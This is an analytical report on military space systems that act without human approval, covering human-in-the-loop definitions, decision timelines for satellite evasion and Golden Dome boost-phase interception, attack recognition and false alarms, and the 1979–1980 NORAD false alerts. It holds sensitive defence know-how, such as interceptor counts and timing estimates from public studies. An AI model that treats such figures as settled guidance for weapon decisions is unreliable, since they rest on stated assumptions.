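# Military Space Systems That Act Without Human Approval, and the Testing They Need Before Deployment

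## What taking the human out of the loop means in military space

Armed forces use satellites to detect missile launches, carry messages, guide ships and aircraft, and track other objects in orbit. Several countries are also developing ways to attack or defend satellites. People on the ground command most of these systems, but some decisions may be needed before people can make them, or while a satellite has no link to the ground. In those cases, a response is possible only if a machine acts on its own.

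Suppose an unknown satellite is closing on a missile warning satellite, which monitors the Earth for the heat of rocket engines. The unknown satellite's owner has announced nothing. A person on the ground or a program on board has to decide whether the warning satellite should move. Moving burns fuel that is hard to replace and may interrupt the monitoring for a while. Staying put does no harm unless the approaching satellite is a weapon, in which case a country could lose the warning satellite and, with it, part of its warning of a nuclear attack.

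The case is awkward because such visits are common. Specialists call them proximity operations, meaning deliberate manoeuvres of one spacecraft close to another. The Chinese satellite TJS-3 came within 6.2 km of the American USA 233 in October 2022, according to tracking data cited by Space.com in *A Chinese spacecraft has been checking out US satellites high above Earth*. Defense One (2024) reported that a Russian satellite of the Luch/Olymp series had come within 30 km of TJS-3, weeks after TJS-3 reached orbit in February 2019. Satellites of that series also stay near Western communications satellites for long periods, apparently to listen in. The United States' GSSAP inspection satellites have likewise made hundreds of manoeuvres since 2014 and closely approached more than a dozen working satellites, according to Russian tracking data in the Secure World Foundation's *US Military and Intelligence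 Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*. A Chinese paper cited by the foundation reports at least 14 uncoordinated approaches to six Chinese satellites.

As far as outsiders can tell, these spacecraft were sent to observe and intercept signals. A person or program guarding the warning satellite will therefore encounter many approaches that are not attacks, and may never encounter an attack.

### What the satellites do and where they fly

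The main American warning satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, scan wide areas for launches, can also dwell on a smaller area, and cue missile defences, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Communications satellites relay orders and data. Navigation satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS), broadcast timed signals that receivers use to work out their position. Other sensors, in orbit and on the ground, track satellites, debris, and missiles in flight. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a layer of low-flying satellites to follow ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and the Space Force plans about 30 more in a higher orbit. *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, a Breaking Defense article on Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence, mentions both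 projects.

Thirteen countries have or are trying to get systems for attacking satellites, according to a Secure World Foundation count reported in Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). GPS World's *SWF* (2026) lists the foundation's five categories: co-orbital weapons, which manoeuvre in orbit to reach their target; direct-ascent weapons, which are missiles that climb straight up from the Earth; electronic warfare; directed energy, such as lasers; and cyber attack. Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites to protect their spacecraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. If bodyguards fly close to the satellites they protect, more spacecraft will loiter near others, which won't make it easier to tell friendly spacecraft from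 threats.

A satellite's orbit strongly affects who can control it. In geosynchronous orbit, at an altitude of 35,786 km, a satellite circles the Earth once a day, matching the planet's rotation. If it also orbits above the equator, the orbit is geostationary. The satellite then stays over one spot on the ground, so a single ground station can keep in continuous contact with it. A satellite that moves a few tens of kilometres higher or lower drifts past its neighbours, and inspection satellites use this drift to travel from one target to the next. Each kilometre of difference in height produces about 9.4 km (3π) of drift per orbit, so a 50 km difference produces about 470 km a day.

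Satellites in low Earth orbit, which starts a few hundred kilometres up, circle the planet in roughly an hour and a half, and each one passes out of view of any given place within minutes. An interceptor in low orbit stays within shooting distance of a target on the ground for only about seven to ten minutes, as Breaking Defense notes, so keeping one in range at all times takes a large fleet. For the same reason, operators lose contact with a low-flying satellite for much of each orbit unless relay satellites or a chain of ground stations fill the gaps.

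### Where the human stands

Officers and engineers describe human control by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting.

A human is *in the loop* when the machine proposes an action but cannot take it until a person approves. The warning satellite's software would detect the approaching object, plan an escape burn and wait for an officer's approval. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts without approval while a person watches and can stop it. In that case, the burn would go ahead unless the officer cancelled it. A human is *out of the loop* when no person can approve or stop the individual action in time. The satellite would move, and the officer would learn about it afterwards from the data it sent down.

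The words "in time" are important in that last definition. If a supervisor's cancel command needs a minute to take effect, she is on the loop for a burn that the satellite announces five minutes ahead, but out of the loop for one it announces ten seconds ahead, whatever the operating manual calls the arrangement. A broken radio link can also take her out of the loop. A satellite with permission to act under supervision can then act with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made it stand down when the link fails. A satellite that needs approval can't act at all without the link.

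Even when the human is "out of the loop," a commander may have given the machine permission in advance to take stated actions under stated conditions, which is called *delegated authority*. A hypothetical order might tell a spacecraft to move if an unidentified object is within 20 km and still closing, the ground has not answered for ten minutes, and the burn uses less than a set amount of fuel. The commander has exercised judgment, but did so earlier and about a class of events, without seeing the specific event that occurred.

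Taking the human out of the loop does not require artificial intelligence. A few lines of code that fire a satellite's thrusters when another object comes within a fixed distance remove the human as completely as a neural network would. Many military AI tools, meanwhile, leave the decision to people. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) describes mission-specific US Space Force tools that analyse launch activity and help missile warning operators identify the threats they are tracking. The official US definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, so it excludes a satellite that only dodges, even if no human approves the move.

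Whether a satellite "is autonomous" often has no single answer, because one satellite can have the human in all three positions at once. Suppose the warning satellite carries a small jammer for self-defence. The human is out of the loop for routine upkeep, because the software makes thousands of small corrections a day to keep the telescope pointed at the Earth and the batteries warm, and nobody could step in on any one of them. The human is on the loop for dodging, which the satellite may do by itself, though an officer has two minutes to cancel. The human is in the loop for the jammer, which stays silent until someone approves its use. These positions can also change over time. A commander might let the satellite dodge unsupervised during a crisis, when she expects to lose the link, and withdraw the permission a week later. An assurance that "there is a human in the loop" therefore means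 little unless it specifies which act it covers and when.

### Four kinds of act

The acts that military space systems take without human approval differ in whom they affect and in whether anyone can undo them. Sorting them this way is better than sorting them by hardware, because the same co-orbital satellite can photograph, jam or ram another satellite.

*Routine control* covers pointing, power, temperature, and the small burns that keep a satellite in position. It goes on all the time and doesn't affect anyone else's spacecraft as long as it works. Machines already do much of it, with little controversy. A bad command can cripple a satellite as thoroughly as an enemy could, but the owner bears the loss.

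An *evasive manoeuvre* is a burn to get away from a threat. Here too a mistake mostly harms the satellite's owner, who loses fuel and coverage, unless the new path crosses someone else's. But an opponent can observe what triggers the manoeuvre. If approaching within a certain distance always triggers it, the opponent can approach repeatedly until the satellite runs out of fuel, or time an approach so that the satellite is pointing the wrong way at a chosen moment.

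*Reversible interference* disrupts somebody else's system only while the interference lasts. The standard example is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out a radio signal with noise. Breaking Defense reported that jammers that keep receivers on the ground from picking up GPS and similar signals are now in rampant use. According to *Space competition is becoming more operational*, a second-hand summary of the Secure World Foundation's findings in Developments Today, non-destructive methods are the only ones that armed forces actively use against satellites in current operations. Although the equipment recovers, the consequences may be permanent. If an aircraft loses navigation at a critical moment, the signal may return too late to help. A government whose warning satellite falls silent during a crisis may take the silence for the start of an attack. The boundary between reversible and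 destructive interference is also unclear in places, because a laser that dazzles a camera at low power may ruin it at higher power.

*Destructive interception* means breaking the target, whether a satellite or a missile, and it can't be undone. Wreckage from a satellite also endangers others in nearby orbits. Weapons tests by the United States, Russia, China and India made 6,851 catalogued pieces of debris, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. The next edition, *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026), put the number still in orbit at 2,773. Intercepting a missile early in its flight leaves less debris in orbit, because most of the pieces fall back to Earth. But if the supposed missile was a rocket carrying a weather satellite, the defender has attacked another country's peaceful launch.

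A *false alarm*, a harmless event that the system treats as an attack, may waste some fuel if the system responds by dodging, but it may start a war if the system responds by shooting. A good argument for letting the system dodge without human approval therefore gives little reason to let it shoot without approval.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025, could involve destructive interception on the largest scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that it is to combine existing sensors and interceptors with new ones to protect the United States from what the Pentagon calls "aerial attacks from any foe". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a more modest first stage, due in 2028, against surprise strikes on the national leadership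 and attacks by "rogue" states, followed by a second stage with newer technology by 2035. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has testified that it will cost $185 billion through delivery in 2035, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program*, and news reports still gave that figure on 30 November 2026. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated about $1.2 trillion for a system broadly in line with Trump's order, including 20 years of operation. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different designs; the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on its own. Much of the gap comes from *space-based interceptors*, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes as satellites that would ram a missile during its boost phase, the first minutes of flight while its engines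 burn. They make up about 70 percent of the CBO's acquisition costs, or some $700 billion, and the 7,800 that it assumed could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Trump's order required these interceptors, but in April 2026 Guetlein told Congress that he would not produce them unless they proved "affordable and scalable", according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026).

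The contest to build the armed satellites continues nonetheless, with flight tests due from 2027. In August 2026, Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed the first round of ground tests. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* relayed a Bloomberg report of 30 November that seems inconsistent with his announcement. It said defence officials had dropped five firms from parts of the contest because they had not done well enough at that same milestone. The Pentagon had not commented. Three of the five, including SpaceX, had been writing the satellites' control software, which in practice determines the human's role.

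The programme's public statements do not make clear what that position will be. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, has said that AI will "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which suggests a human in the loop. In the same speech, according to Breaking Defense, she said she expected greater autonomy to change how the United States uses its weapons and to reduce the number of people needed to run them. These statements can both be true if commanders can adjust the degree of automation case by case. The programme office has meanwhile put the command and control system through several tests, which Holmes said it "passed with flying colors". DefenseScoop noted in *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that details of those tests are hard to obtain.

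## How much time an attack in space leaves for a decision

When a person must approve a satellite's response to an attack, the response takes seven steps. A sensor detects something, a radio link carries the data to the ground, computers turn the data into a track, and someone works out what the track means. Someone with authority then approves a response, an antenna sends the command, and the satellite carries it out. All seven steps have to fit between the first detectable sign of the attack and the last moment when a response would still help.

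The last moment when acting can still help may come well before the impact. A satellite that changes its speed by one metre per second is only 60 metres from its old path a minute later, so an escape burn that starts ten seconds before a collision is nearly useless, whether a person or a computer ordered it. An onboard computer saves the two radio trips and most of the time that people spend on interpretation and approval, but it can't make the sensor detect the threat sooner or increase the thrusters' force.

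### How operators send a command today

The usual procedure for controlling satellites in low orbit is slow. *Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms* (Poole, Bettinger and Reith, 2021) describes how a satellite sends down its data when it comes within view of a ground antenna, and staff at an operations centre then look for faults and decide whether anything needs changing. If the satellite has to move, one team member writes the commands, several others review them, and an operator sends them at the next scheduled contact. Operators adopted this hands-on method partly because early satellites had little computing power. Many newer satellites carry something like an ordinary personal computer and can find and correct some faults faster than staff on the ground could.

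Waiting for the next contact with a satellite can take longer than all the other steps in responding to an attack combined. At an altitude of 500 km, a satellite stays above the horizon of any one ground station for at most 12 minutes of a 95-minute orbit. On many orbits it doesn't come into view of that station at all, because the Earth has turned. An operator with a single station may therefore wait for hours. Operators of geostationary satellites don't have to wait, because their satellites stay in view.

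Much of the remaining delay comes from habits that suit routine corrections, which can wait. A team could write and review an escape burn months ahead and store it on board, so that a short code would start it. A government could also let the officer on duty send that code without asking a general. Together, these changes might cut the time people need from hours to a minute or two, while still leaving the decision to a human.

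### The signal-delay claim

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an essay in The Space Review, gives the example of an American warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has "mere seconds" to dodge an approaching weapon or defend itself. The essay argues that the "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and its command centre makes autonomy "an absolute physical necessity".

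Signal delay is the smallest part of the time needed to respond to an attack in Earth orbit. Light covers the 35,786 km to geosynchronous orbit in 0.12 seconds, or 0.14 seconds if the ground station is at the very edge of the satellite's view, about 41,700 km away. A warning can therefore come down and a command go back up in roughly a quarter of a second, about as long as a person takes to press a button after seeing a light. A Mars rover, by contrast, has to act autonomously because a message takes between three and 22 minutes to travel one way.

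Part of the delay the essay describes comes from an operator seeing the threat on a screen, analysing the geometry and getting approval through the chain of command. Better displays, rehearsals and a shorter chain of command could speed up all of these steps, but they can't make signals travel faster than light. If the case for autonomy rests on slow procedure, the armed forces should at least try to fix the procedure first.

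The essay's argument about jamming is stronger. An attacker who cuts the radio link leaves the satellite unable to request human approval, and the delay becomes what the essay calls "practical infinity". But a cut link is a different problem from a slow one. Relay satellites and radios that resist jamming may restore a cut link, but they would not shorten the delay caused by the speed of light.

### Shooting at a rising missile

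Decision time is shortest in boost-phase interception, where a weapon in orbit has to hit a missile before its engines stop. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defences against North Korean intercontinental missiles, gives the most detailed public timetable. It models the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds, and the older, liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds.

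| Seconds after launch | Solid fuel (Hwasong-18) | Liquid fuel (Hwasong-15) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the missile | 30 | 45 |
| Computers have a firing solution | 45 | 65 |
| Interceptor leaves, if people get 30 seconds | 75 | 95 |
| Latest useful hit, protecting Alaska too | 145 | 260 |
| Latest useful hit, leaving out Alaska and northern cities | 165 | 285 |

A firing solution is the first usable estimate of where an interceptor could meet the missile. The study group calls any wait after that *decision time*. The defence can use this time to check whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other missile or a trick, to resolve problems in its own system, and to improve its estimate of the missile's path.

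If North Korea launched a Hwasong-18, the defence would not know about it for the first 30 seconds. A computer would have a firing solution by second 45. If the defence allows 30 seconds for a decision, its officers have until second 75 to read the display, judge the launch, approve the shot and get the order to the interceptor. Radio transmission takes less than one of those 30 seconds. The interceptor then has 90 seconds to reach the missile, or 70 if the defence must also protect Alaska. An officer who is already watching and has the authority to fire could decide within the 30 seconds, but there would be no time for a conference call with a minister.

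The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one solid-fuel missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit if they fired almost automatically, and at least 3,600 if they fired after a 30-second pause for a decision. A rough calculation shows why. The study's interceptors accelerate at ten times the force of gravity to 4 km per second. In 120 seconds, such an interceptor gets about 400 km from its starting point, and losing 30 seconds cuts that to about 280 km. The area it can guard shrinks with the square of that distance, so it roughly halves, and the defence needs about twice as many interceptors. By the same calculation, a full minute of decision time would multiply the original number by about six.

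Pausing for human approval requires far fewer extra interceptors against a single liquid-fuel missile, because its engines burn for longer. The study group's estimate rises only from 400 interceptors to 500. A boost-phase defence against a few old liquid-fuel missiles could therefore include human approval, but North Korea has already tested faster-burning solid-fuel missiles.

A designer could instead keep the number of interceptors fixed and make each one faster. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calculated how heavy this would make the satellites in Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kg each. He assumed that the missile burns for three minutes and must be hit at least five seconds before it burns out, which leaves the interceptor 130 seconds if it fires at once and 100 seconds if it waits 30 seconds.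 If the satellites were spread evenly along their orbits, each would need a mass of 855 kg to fire at once and 2,490 kg to allow the wait. In the company's original layout, with satellites in groups of five, interceptors that waited couldn't cover the gaps even at 15 times the acceleration of gravity.

On present evidence, even a machine should wait beyond second 45 before firing, and Wright gives good reasons why. Between detection and second 45 the missile travels less than 10 km up or along, so the defence can learn little about what it is or where it is going. By second 75 it has travelled about 70 km, and the first stage of a solid-fuel missile has burned out, which confirms the type. An interceptor launched too early also has to carry more fuel to correct its course. Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that tracking with AI would permit very early shots, and the American Physical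 Society's group allows that machine learning and better sensors might save time, but nobody has estimated how much.

The machine would spend part of the 30 seconds waiting for data anyway, and people can watch the same data as it arrives. But the most useful information comes near the end of the wait. An officer who has to approve the shot needs some seconds after that, and each one reduces the interceptor's reach. An officer who only has to stop a mistaken shot can object at any point before the interceptor leaves, and if she sees nothing wrong, the shot isn't delayed.

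Some attacks leave less time than the North Korean example. Lamb (2026) notes in *The "Golden Dome"* that a missile from the nearest Russian base would need to boost for only 150 seconds to reach Seattle. After a 30-second pause, an interceptor would have at most 75 seconds to reach the missile. With that pause, he estimates that defending against a single solid-fuel missile would require 4,000 interceptors. According to Wright, Defense Department studies have shown that designers could build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute. A defence with a firing solution at second 45 would then have almost no time left, even if it did not wait for human approval.

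These estimates depend on one another. Lamb chaired the American Physical Society's study, and Wright starts from the same 45 seconds. Better sensors could make that starting point earlier, but they are unlikely to give people minutes to decide, because better detection doesn't change when the engines stop.

The defence may also care where the warhead lands, because a hit on the rocket can leave the warhead intact but make it fall short of its target. According to the Arms Control Association, an earlier American Physical Society study found that a North Korean missile aimed at the American interior would have to be hit within a specific ten-second window to keep its payload from falling on Russia. If approval came fifteen seconds late, the interception might still save the target city but drop a live warhead on a third country. Lamb warned at the time, in SpaceWar's *Missile Defense Strategy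 Not Feasible Warns American Physical Society Study*, that the defence might even have to decide before it knew whether the rocket was a missile or a space mission.

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, describe a large attack in which the system must match hundreds of launches with interceptors in seconds, "with no time for a human decision on each shot" (*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, 2026). They are surely right that no one could approve each shot. One person could still approve the whole response at once, although the machine would fill in the details of the plan she approved.

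General Guetlein is quoted as saying that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat speeds up. But a surprise attack comes in peacetime. If the system requires human approval then, the country must either buy enough interceptors to stop the first missiles despite the delay, or accept that some may get through.

### Attacks on satellites

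A missile that climbs straight up at a satellite leaves somewhat more time. To reach 500 km, it coasts for about five minutes after its engines stop, and a flatter path to a more distant target can take around twenty minutes in all. The Aerospace Corporation's *Kinetic Physical Attack* describes the launch as easy to detect and often easy to attribute. If it takes a minute or two to detect the launch and work out which satellite the missile is heading for, the defender may have four minutes left in the shorter case.

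An alert crew could send a prepared escape command in four minutes if it had a link to the satellite. But the attacker fires when the satellite comes within reach, usually near the attacker's own territory, where the satellite's owner is least likely to have a ground station. Without a relay satellite, the crew may know about the attack but be unable to send the command.

An autonomous dodge might not achieve much here. A burn that changes the satellite's speed by one metre per second moves it 240 metres in four minutes. The Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) explains that the weapon's last stage, the kill vehicle, has its own guidance. It can therefore steer to follow the satellite. Dodging would work only against a weapon with little fuel or poor aim. An autonomous system might do more good by transferring the satellite's work to other satellites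 before the hit.

A country that wants to shoot down a satellite at a time of its choosing has time to ask its highest officials, so the need for speed does not justify delegating the decision. An old American plan for an anti-satellite weapon, described on a Federation of American Scientists page, called for a launch once the target came within reach, generally within an hour, and only on the order of the National Command Authority, meaning the president and the secretary of defence.

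A weapon that approaches in orbit is usually slower still. The Soviet Union's *Istrebitel Sputnikov* ("satellite destroyer") went into an orbit near its target. It needed 90 to 200 minutes, or one or two trips around the Earth, to get close enough to explode, according to an encyclopedia article at doc.surf. In geosynchronous orbit, the approach can take days.

In the earlier example of the missile warning satellite, the unannounced visitor flies 50 km lower, so it gains about 470 km a day. If American trackers first notice it 470 km away, they have about a day before it passes underneath. Suppose the trackers take three hours to confirm its orbit, analysts take four to compare it with earlier visits and ask the owner what it is doing, the operations team takes two to write and review an escape burn, and the commander takes one to approve it. These durations are guesses that assume nobody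 hurries. The command then reaches the satellite in a fraction of a second, leaving fourteen hours for the burn to work. Changing the satellite's velocity by ten centimetres per second moves it 5 km in that time, and the altered orbit carries it farther.

To attack, the passing visitor would have to cross the last 50 km to the warning satellite. Flying straight there would take 83 minutes at 10 metres per second, a little over eight minutes at 100 metres per second, and 50 seconds at one kilometre per second, which would require a small rocket rather than ordinary satellite thrusters. Real visitors have come much closer. TJS-3 passed 6.2 km from USA 233, a distance that would take about a minute to cross at 100 metres per second.

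An attack in geosynchronous orbit can therefore leave only the "mere seconds" that The Space Review describes, if the attacker is already very near or carries a fast weapon. By then people have usually had many hours to act, but they have good reasons to wait. Most approaching satellites are harmless, moving uses fuel, and a commander who waits will know more. If she waits until the approaching satellite's purpose is obvious, there may be time to move only if her own satellite acts without human approval.

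The operator can avoid part of this dilemma by authorizing a response in advance. During the quiet hours, she studies the approaching object, has her team load a reviewed burn, and commands the satellite to carry it out if the object comes within a stated distance. No human approves the burn in the final minute, but the permission covers only one object on one day, which is much narrower than a standing order about every object that comes near.

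### Jamming and lasers

A jamming signal or dazzling laser beam from the ground reaches a satellite 500 km up in less than two thousandths of a second and starts interfering on arrival. The time left for a decision therefore depends on how long the satellite can tolerate the interference.

How quickly operators must respond to jamming depends on what the signal is used for. Losing an hour of routine communications may do little harm, while a lost warning message may matter within seconds. Jamming is also so common that operators can't treat every case as an emergency. Software can immediately change frequency or turn an antenna away from the noise, and there is little reason to require a person's approval for either. But commanders generally have time to locate the jammer and discuss whether to attack it, because its signal can be traced for as long as it transmits, even if the delay harms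 the people who need the jammed signal.

A satellite's camera may need protecting faster than its radio. If a strong laser can damage the detector almost instantly, the satellite has to close a shutter or turn the camera away without waiting for a person. This is the one case where the quarter-second of signal delay might matter, though a person would react too slowly even without it. Shutting the camera doesn't harm the laser's owner, but it stops the satellite from watching, which may be what the owner wanted. A laser on the ground can reach a satellite at 500 km for at most 12 minutes per pass, but the decision to strike back can take longer because the building that houses the laser will still be there afterwards.

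Even if a slowly approaching spacecraft is still a day away, people on the ground can't use those 24 hours if the attacker jams every command to the warning satellite. An attacker who knows that the satellite may not move without approval has good reason to jam the link first. The satellite then needs either another route for its orders or permission that it received before the link went down.

### Where approval is impossible

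A human cannot approve each act when the communications link is lost, when a sensor must shield itself at once, or when a nearby spacecraft suddenly attacks at high speed. It is also practically impossible for a human to approve every shot separately against a large salvo of solid-fuel missiles. Better staff work would not change any of these cases, except by restoring a lost link.

Getting human approval is inconvenient but possible during a slow approach, when deciding whether to strike back at a jammer or laser, and when planning an attack on another party's satellite. Approval is harder to get in time during a direct-ascent missile attack. A prepared crew with a working link could respond in time, but most crews today probably could not.

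A shot at a single solid-fuel missile is harder to classify. A person could have thirty seconds to decide whether to fire if the government paid for more than twice as many interceptors. Whether the extra time is worth the money depends on how good a decision anyone can make in thirty seconds.

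## How a machine recognises an attack and how it gets it wrong

Officers and computers both have to recognise an attack from sensor readings, however much time they have. They must use the readings to work out an object's path, classify the object or its behaviour, and then judge what its owner intends. An error at any stage carries over into the later ones. Judging intent is the hardest stage because sensors don't measure it.

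### From readings to a track

A single sensor reading contains little information. A telescope gives the direction of a moving point of light, a radar can add its distance, and an infrared satellite gives the position and brightness of something hot. Small errors in direction matter because satellites are so far away. *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models interpret spacecraft behaviour, assumes that sensors get the direction wrong by one to ten arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). For a telescope on the ground watching a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, that puts the satellite's estimated position off by roughly 175 metres to 1.7 km.

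A *track* is the computer's running estimate of an object's path. The computer fits an orbit to several readings, predicts where the object will be next, and compares the prediction with the next reading. If the two nearly agree, it adjusts the orbit slightly. If the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, it reports that the object has manoeuvred. The computer can mistake sensor noise for a manoeuvre if the threshold is too low and miss small engine burns if it is too high.

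A satellite's track can become inaccurate within days. In October 2026, the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, an American-owned commercial radar satellite, in low orbit. In *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, Buitrago Montenegro (2026) reconstructed the encounter from public orbital data, which gave a new orbit for each satellite about three times a day. By the study's estimate, a one-day prediction of the satellites' relative position would nearly always be accurate to within 1.3 km. The margin grew to 18 km at five days and 213 km at two weeks.

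These predictions also assume that nobody fires an engine. A prediction from the data for 04:40 UTC on 16 October would have shown Cosmos 2612 overtaking ICEYE-X36 and pulling about 100 km ahead. Instead, the Russian satellite stopped closing, and the next data, for 14:14, put it about 3 km behind. It then stayed within 5 km for 41 hours. A program guarding ICEYE-X36 with only the public data would have had no way to determine between those two times that Cosmos 2612 was going to stay. Military sensors can observe satellites more often, but an opponent can still manoeuvre between observations.

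The satellites' calculated closest distance was 39 metres. Since the data were accurate only to about 750 metres, Buitrago Montenegro concludes only that the satellites came within 790 metres of each other. A standing order to dodge at 500 metres would be useless with such data, because the computer couldn't determine when another satellite was that close.

It was also surprisingly hard to establish which satellite had caused the encounter. The manoeuvre detector flagged 23 events for ICEYE-X36 between April and October, all of them tiny and probably noise or minor corrections. Partly because of these events, the rules the study had fixed in advance did not identify the cause. Buitrago Montenegro then replaced one rule with a better test, which removes one satellite's manoeuvres at a time and recalculates the paths. Removing Cosmos 2612's burns makes the encounter disappear, while removing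 ICEYE-X36's hardly changes it. Buitrago Montenegro reports that this change of rule came after the first results. A satellite that must respond within minutes could not wait for a researcher to revise a failed rule.

### From a track to an intention

The next stage is *classification*, which gives the track a label. Missile warning computers compare the heat of a burning engine with recordings of earlier launches. For satellites, the label usually describes behaviour, such as holding position, changing orbit or meeting another spacecraft. *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features* (2025) describes a classifier that combines orbital data with signs of trouble on a satellite's radio link. The classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees. Combining the two kinds of data makes sense because a close approach just as the signal deteriorates is more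 suspicious than either event alone.

Suppose the unknown satellite near the missile warning satellite fires its thrusters and begins to drift closer. It could be starting an inspection or an attack, because a camera and a weapon can use the same orbit to get near. A stuck valve or a mistyped command could also produce the same burn by accident. If all three produce the same track, a computer can't tell them apart from the track alone, however fast it is.

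Later movements may help show why one satellite approached another. At its closest, Cosmos 2612 was moving at about 0.08 metres per second relative to ICEYE-X36, or less than 300 metres an hour. That speed suits photography better than ramming, but a satellite a few hundred metres away could also jam its neighbour, release a smaller object or ram it the next day. Buitrago Montenegro points out that the orbits would have looked the same if the owner had consented, and that ICEYE-X36 may have stayed put because its operator was unaware of the approach, couldn't move the satellite or had given permission.

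Most evidence of intent therefore has to come from other sources, such as the owner's announcements, the satellite's history, and relations between the two countries. Large language models can read that material alongside orbital data. Liu and colleagues tested how well nine models interpret it, using 133 simulated scenarios with noisy readings and written reports that ranged from official statements to rumours. Some reports contradicted each other. One sample question is whether a satellite was most likely keeping station, adjusting its timing in orbit, approaching for a rendezvous, or carrying out an anti-satellite attack.

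Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters was the best model at identifying intent, answering about 68 percent of the scored questions correctly. It rated the threat correctly only 49 percent of the time, and a different model led that task with 67 percent. The model that wrote the best-rated explanations didn't come first at either task, so a clear explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

These scores probably understate what current AI can do. The researchers tested only freely downloadable models of up to 32 billion parameters, because they doubted that anything larger would soon run on a satellite. A ground station could use much stronger models. But the test was also easier than real work, because each simulated scenario had a known answer and its reports contained enough information to work it out. An operator watching a real satellite may lack that information, and may never learn whether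 she was right.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a machine that seldom makes mistakes will produce mostly false alarms if the *base rate*, the share of observed events that are attacks, is low enough.

In an example with invented numbers, a machine observes 10,000 close approaches, 100 of which are hostile. It detects 95 of the hostile approaches and misses five. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,900 harmless ones, which adds 198 false alarms. Only 95 of its 293 alarms, or about 32 percent, are real.

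Now suppose that only one approach in 10,000 is hostile. Among a million approaches there are again 100 attacks, and the machine again catches 95. But it also gives 19,998 false alarms, so only about 0.5 percent of its alarms are real. To make even half of them real, its designers would have to cut the share of harmless approaches it flags from 2 percent to about 0.01 percent, and they would need a great many tests to confirm that they had succeeded.

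If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the share of harmless events flagged, the share of alarms that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The same alarm therefore deserves more trust in a crisis, when the base rate is higher. If one approach in ten were hostile, 84 percent of this machine's alarms would be real. But nobody can measure the base rate of an attack that hasn't happened yet, and the opponent can change it suddenly by deciding to attack.

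*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that American duty officers held 147 conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, about two a week, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They held another 3,703 on routine matters, such as harmless heat sources and changes to the sensors. Only four events led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none of the four was an attack. According to the report, it remains difficult to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections.

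Automation may increase the number of false alarms by letting the armed forces watch more objects. A Space Force official quoted in Defense One's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI* said he didn't know whether one person with automated tools could review 10, 20 or 1,000 objects. If the error rate stays the same, false alarms increase in proportion to the number of harmless events reviewed.

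Tests of a classifier can hide this problem. In *AstroMind*, 25 of the 133 scenarios (19 percent) belong to a category that covers uninvited approaches and anti-satellite attacks. This mixture is reasonable for testing whether a model recognises such events, but a commander could not use even a high score on it to work out what share of the model's alarms in orbit would be real.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

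The four American events involved different errors. On 3 October 1979, a radar built to detect submarine-launched missiles picked up a spent rocket about to fall out of orbit and mistakenly reported it as a launch. Colonel William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser, received a call at four in the morning. He later said it had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. The sensors correctly detected the missiles, but the computed range of possible impact points for one of them seemed to include the United States.

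On 9 November 1979, the warning system itself produced false data when computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a simulated mass Soviet attack as real. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the same false picture appeared at the same time at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defence, wrote that the alarm ended when officers found that other warning systems showed no launches, but his account is second-hand and deserves some caution.

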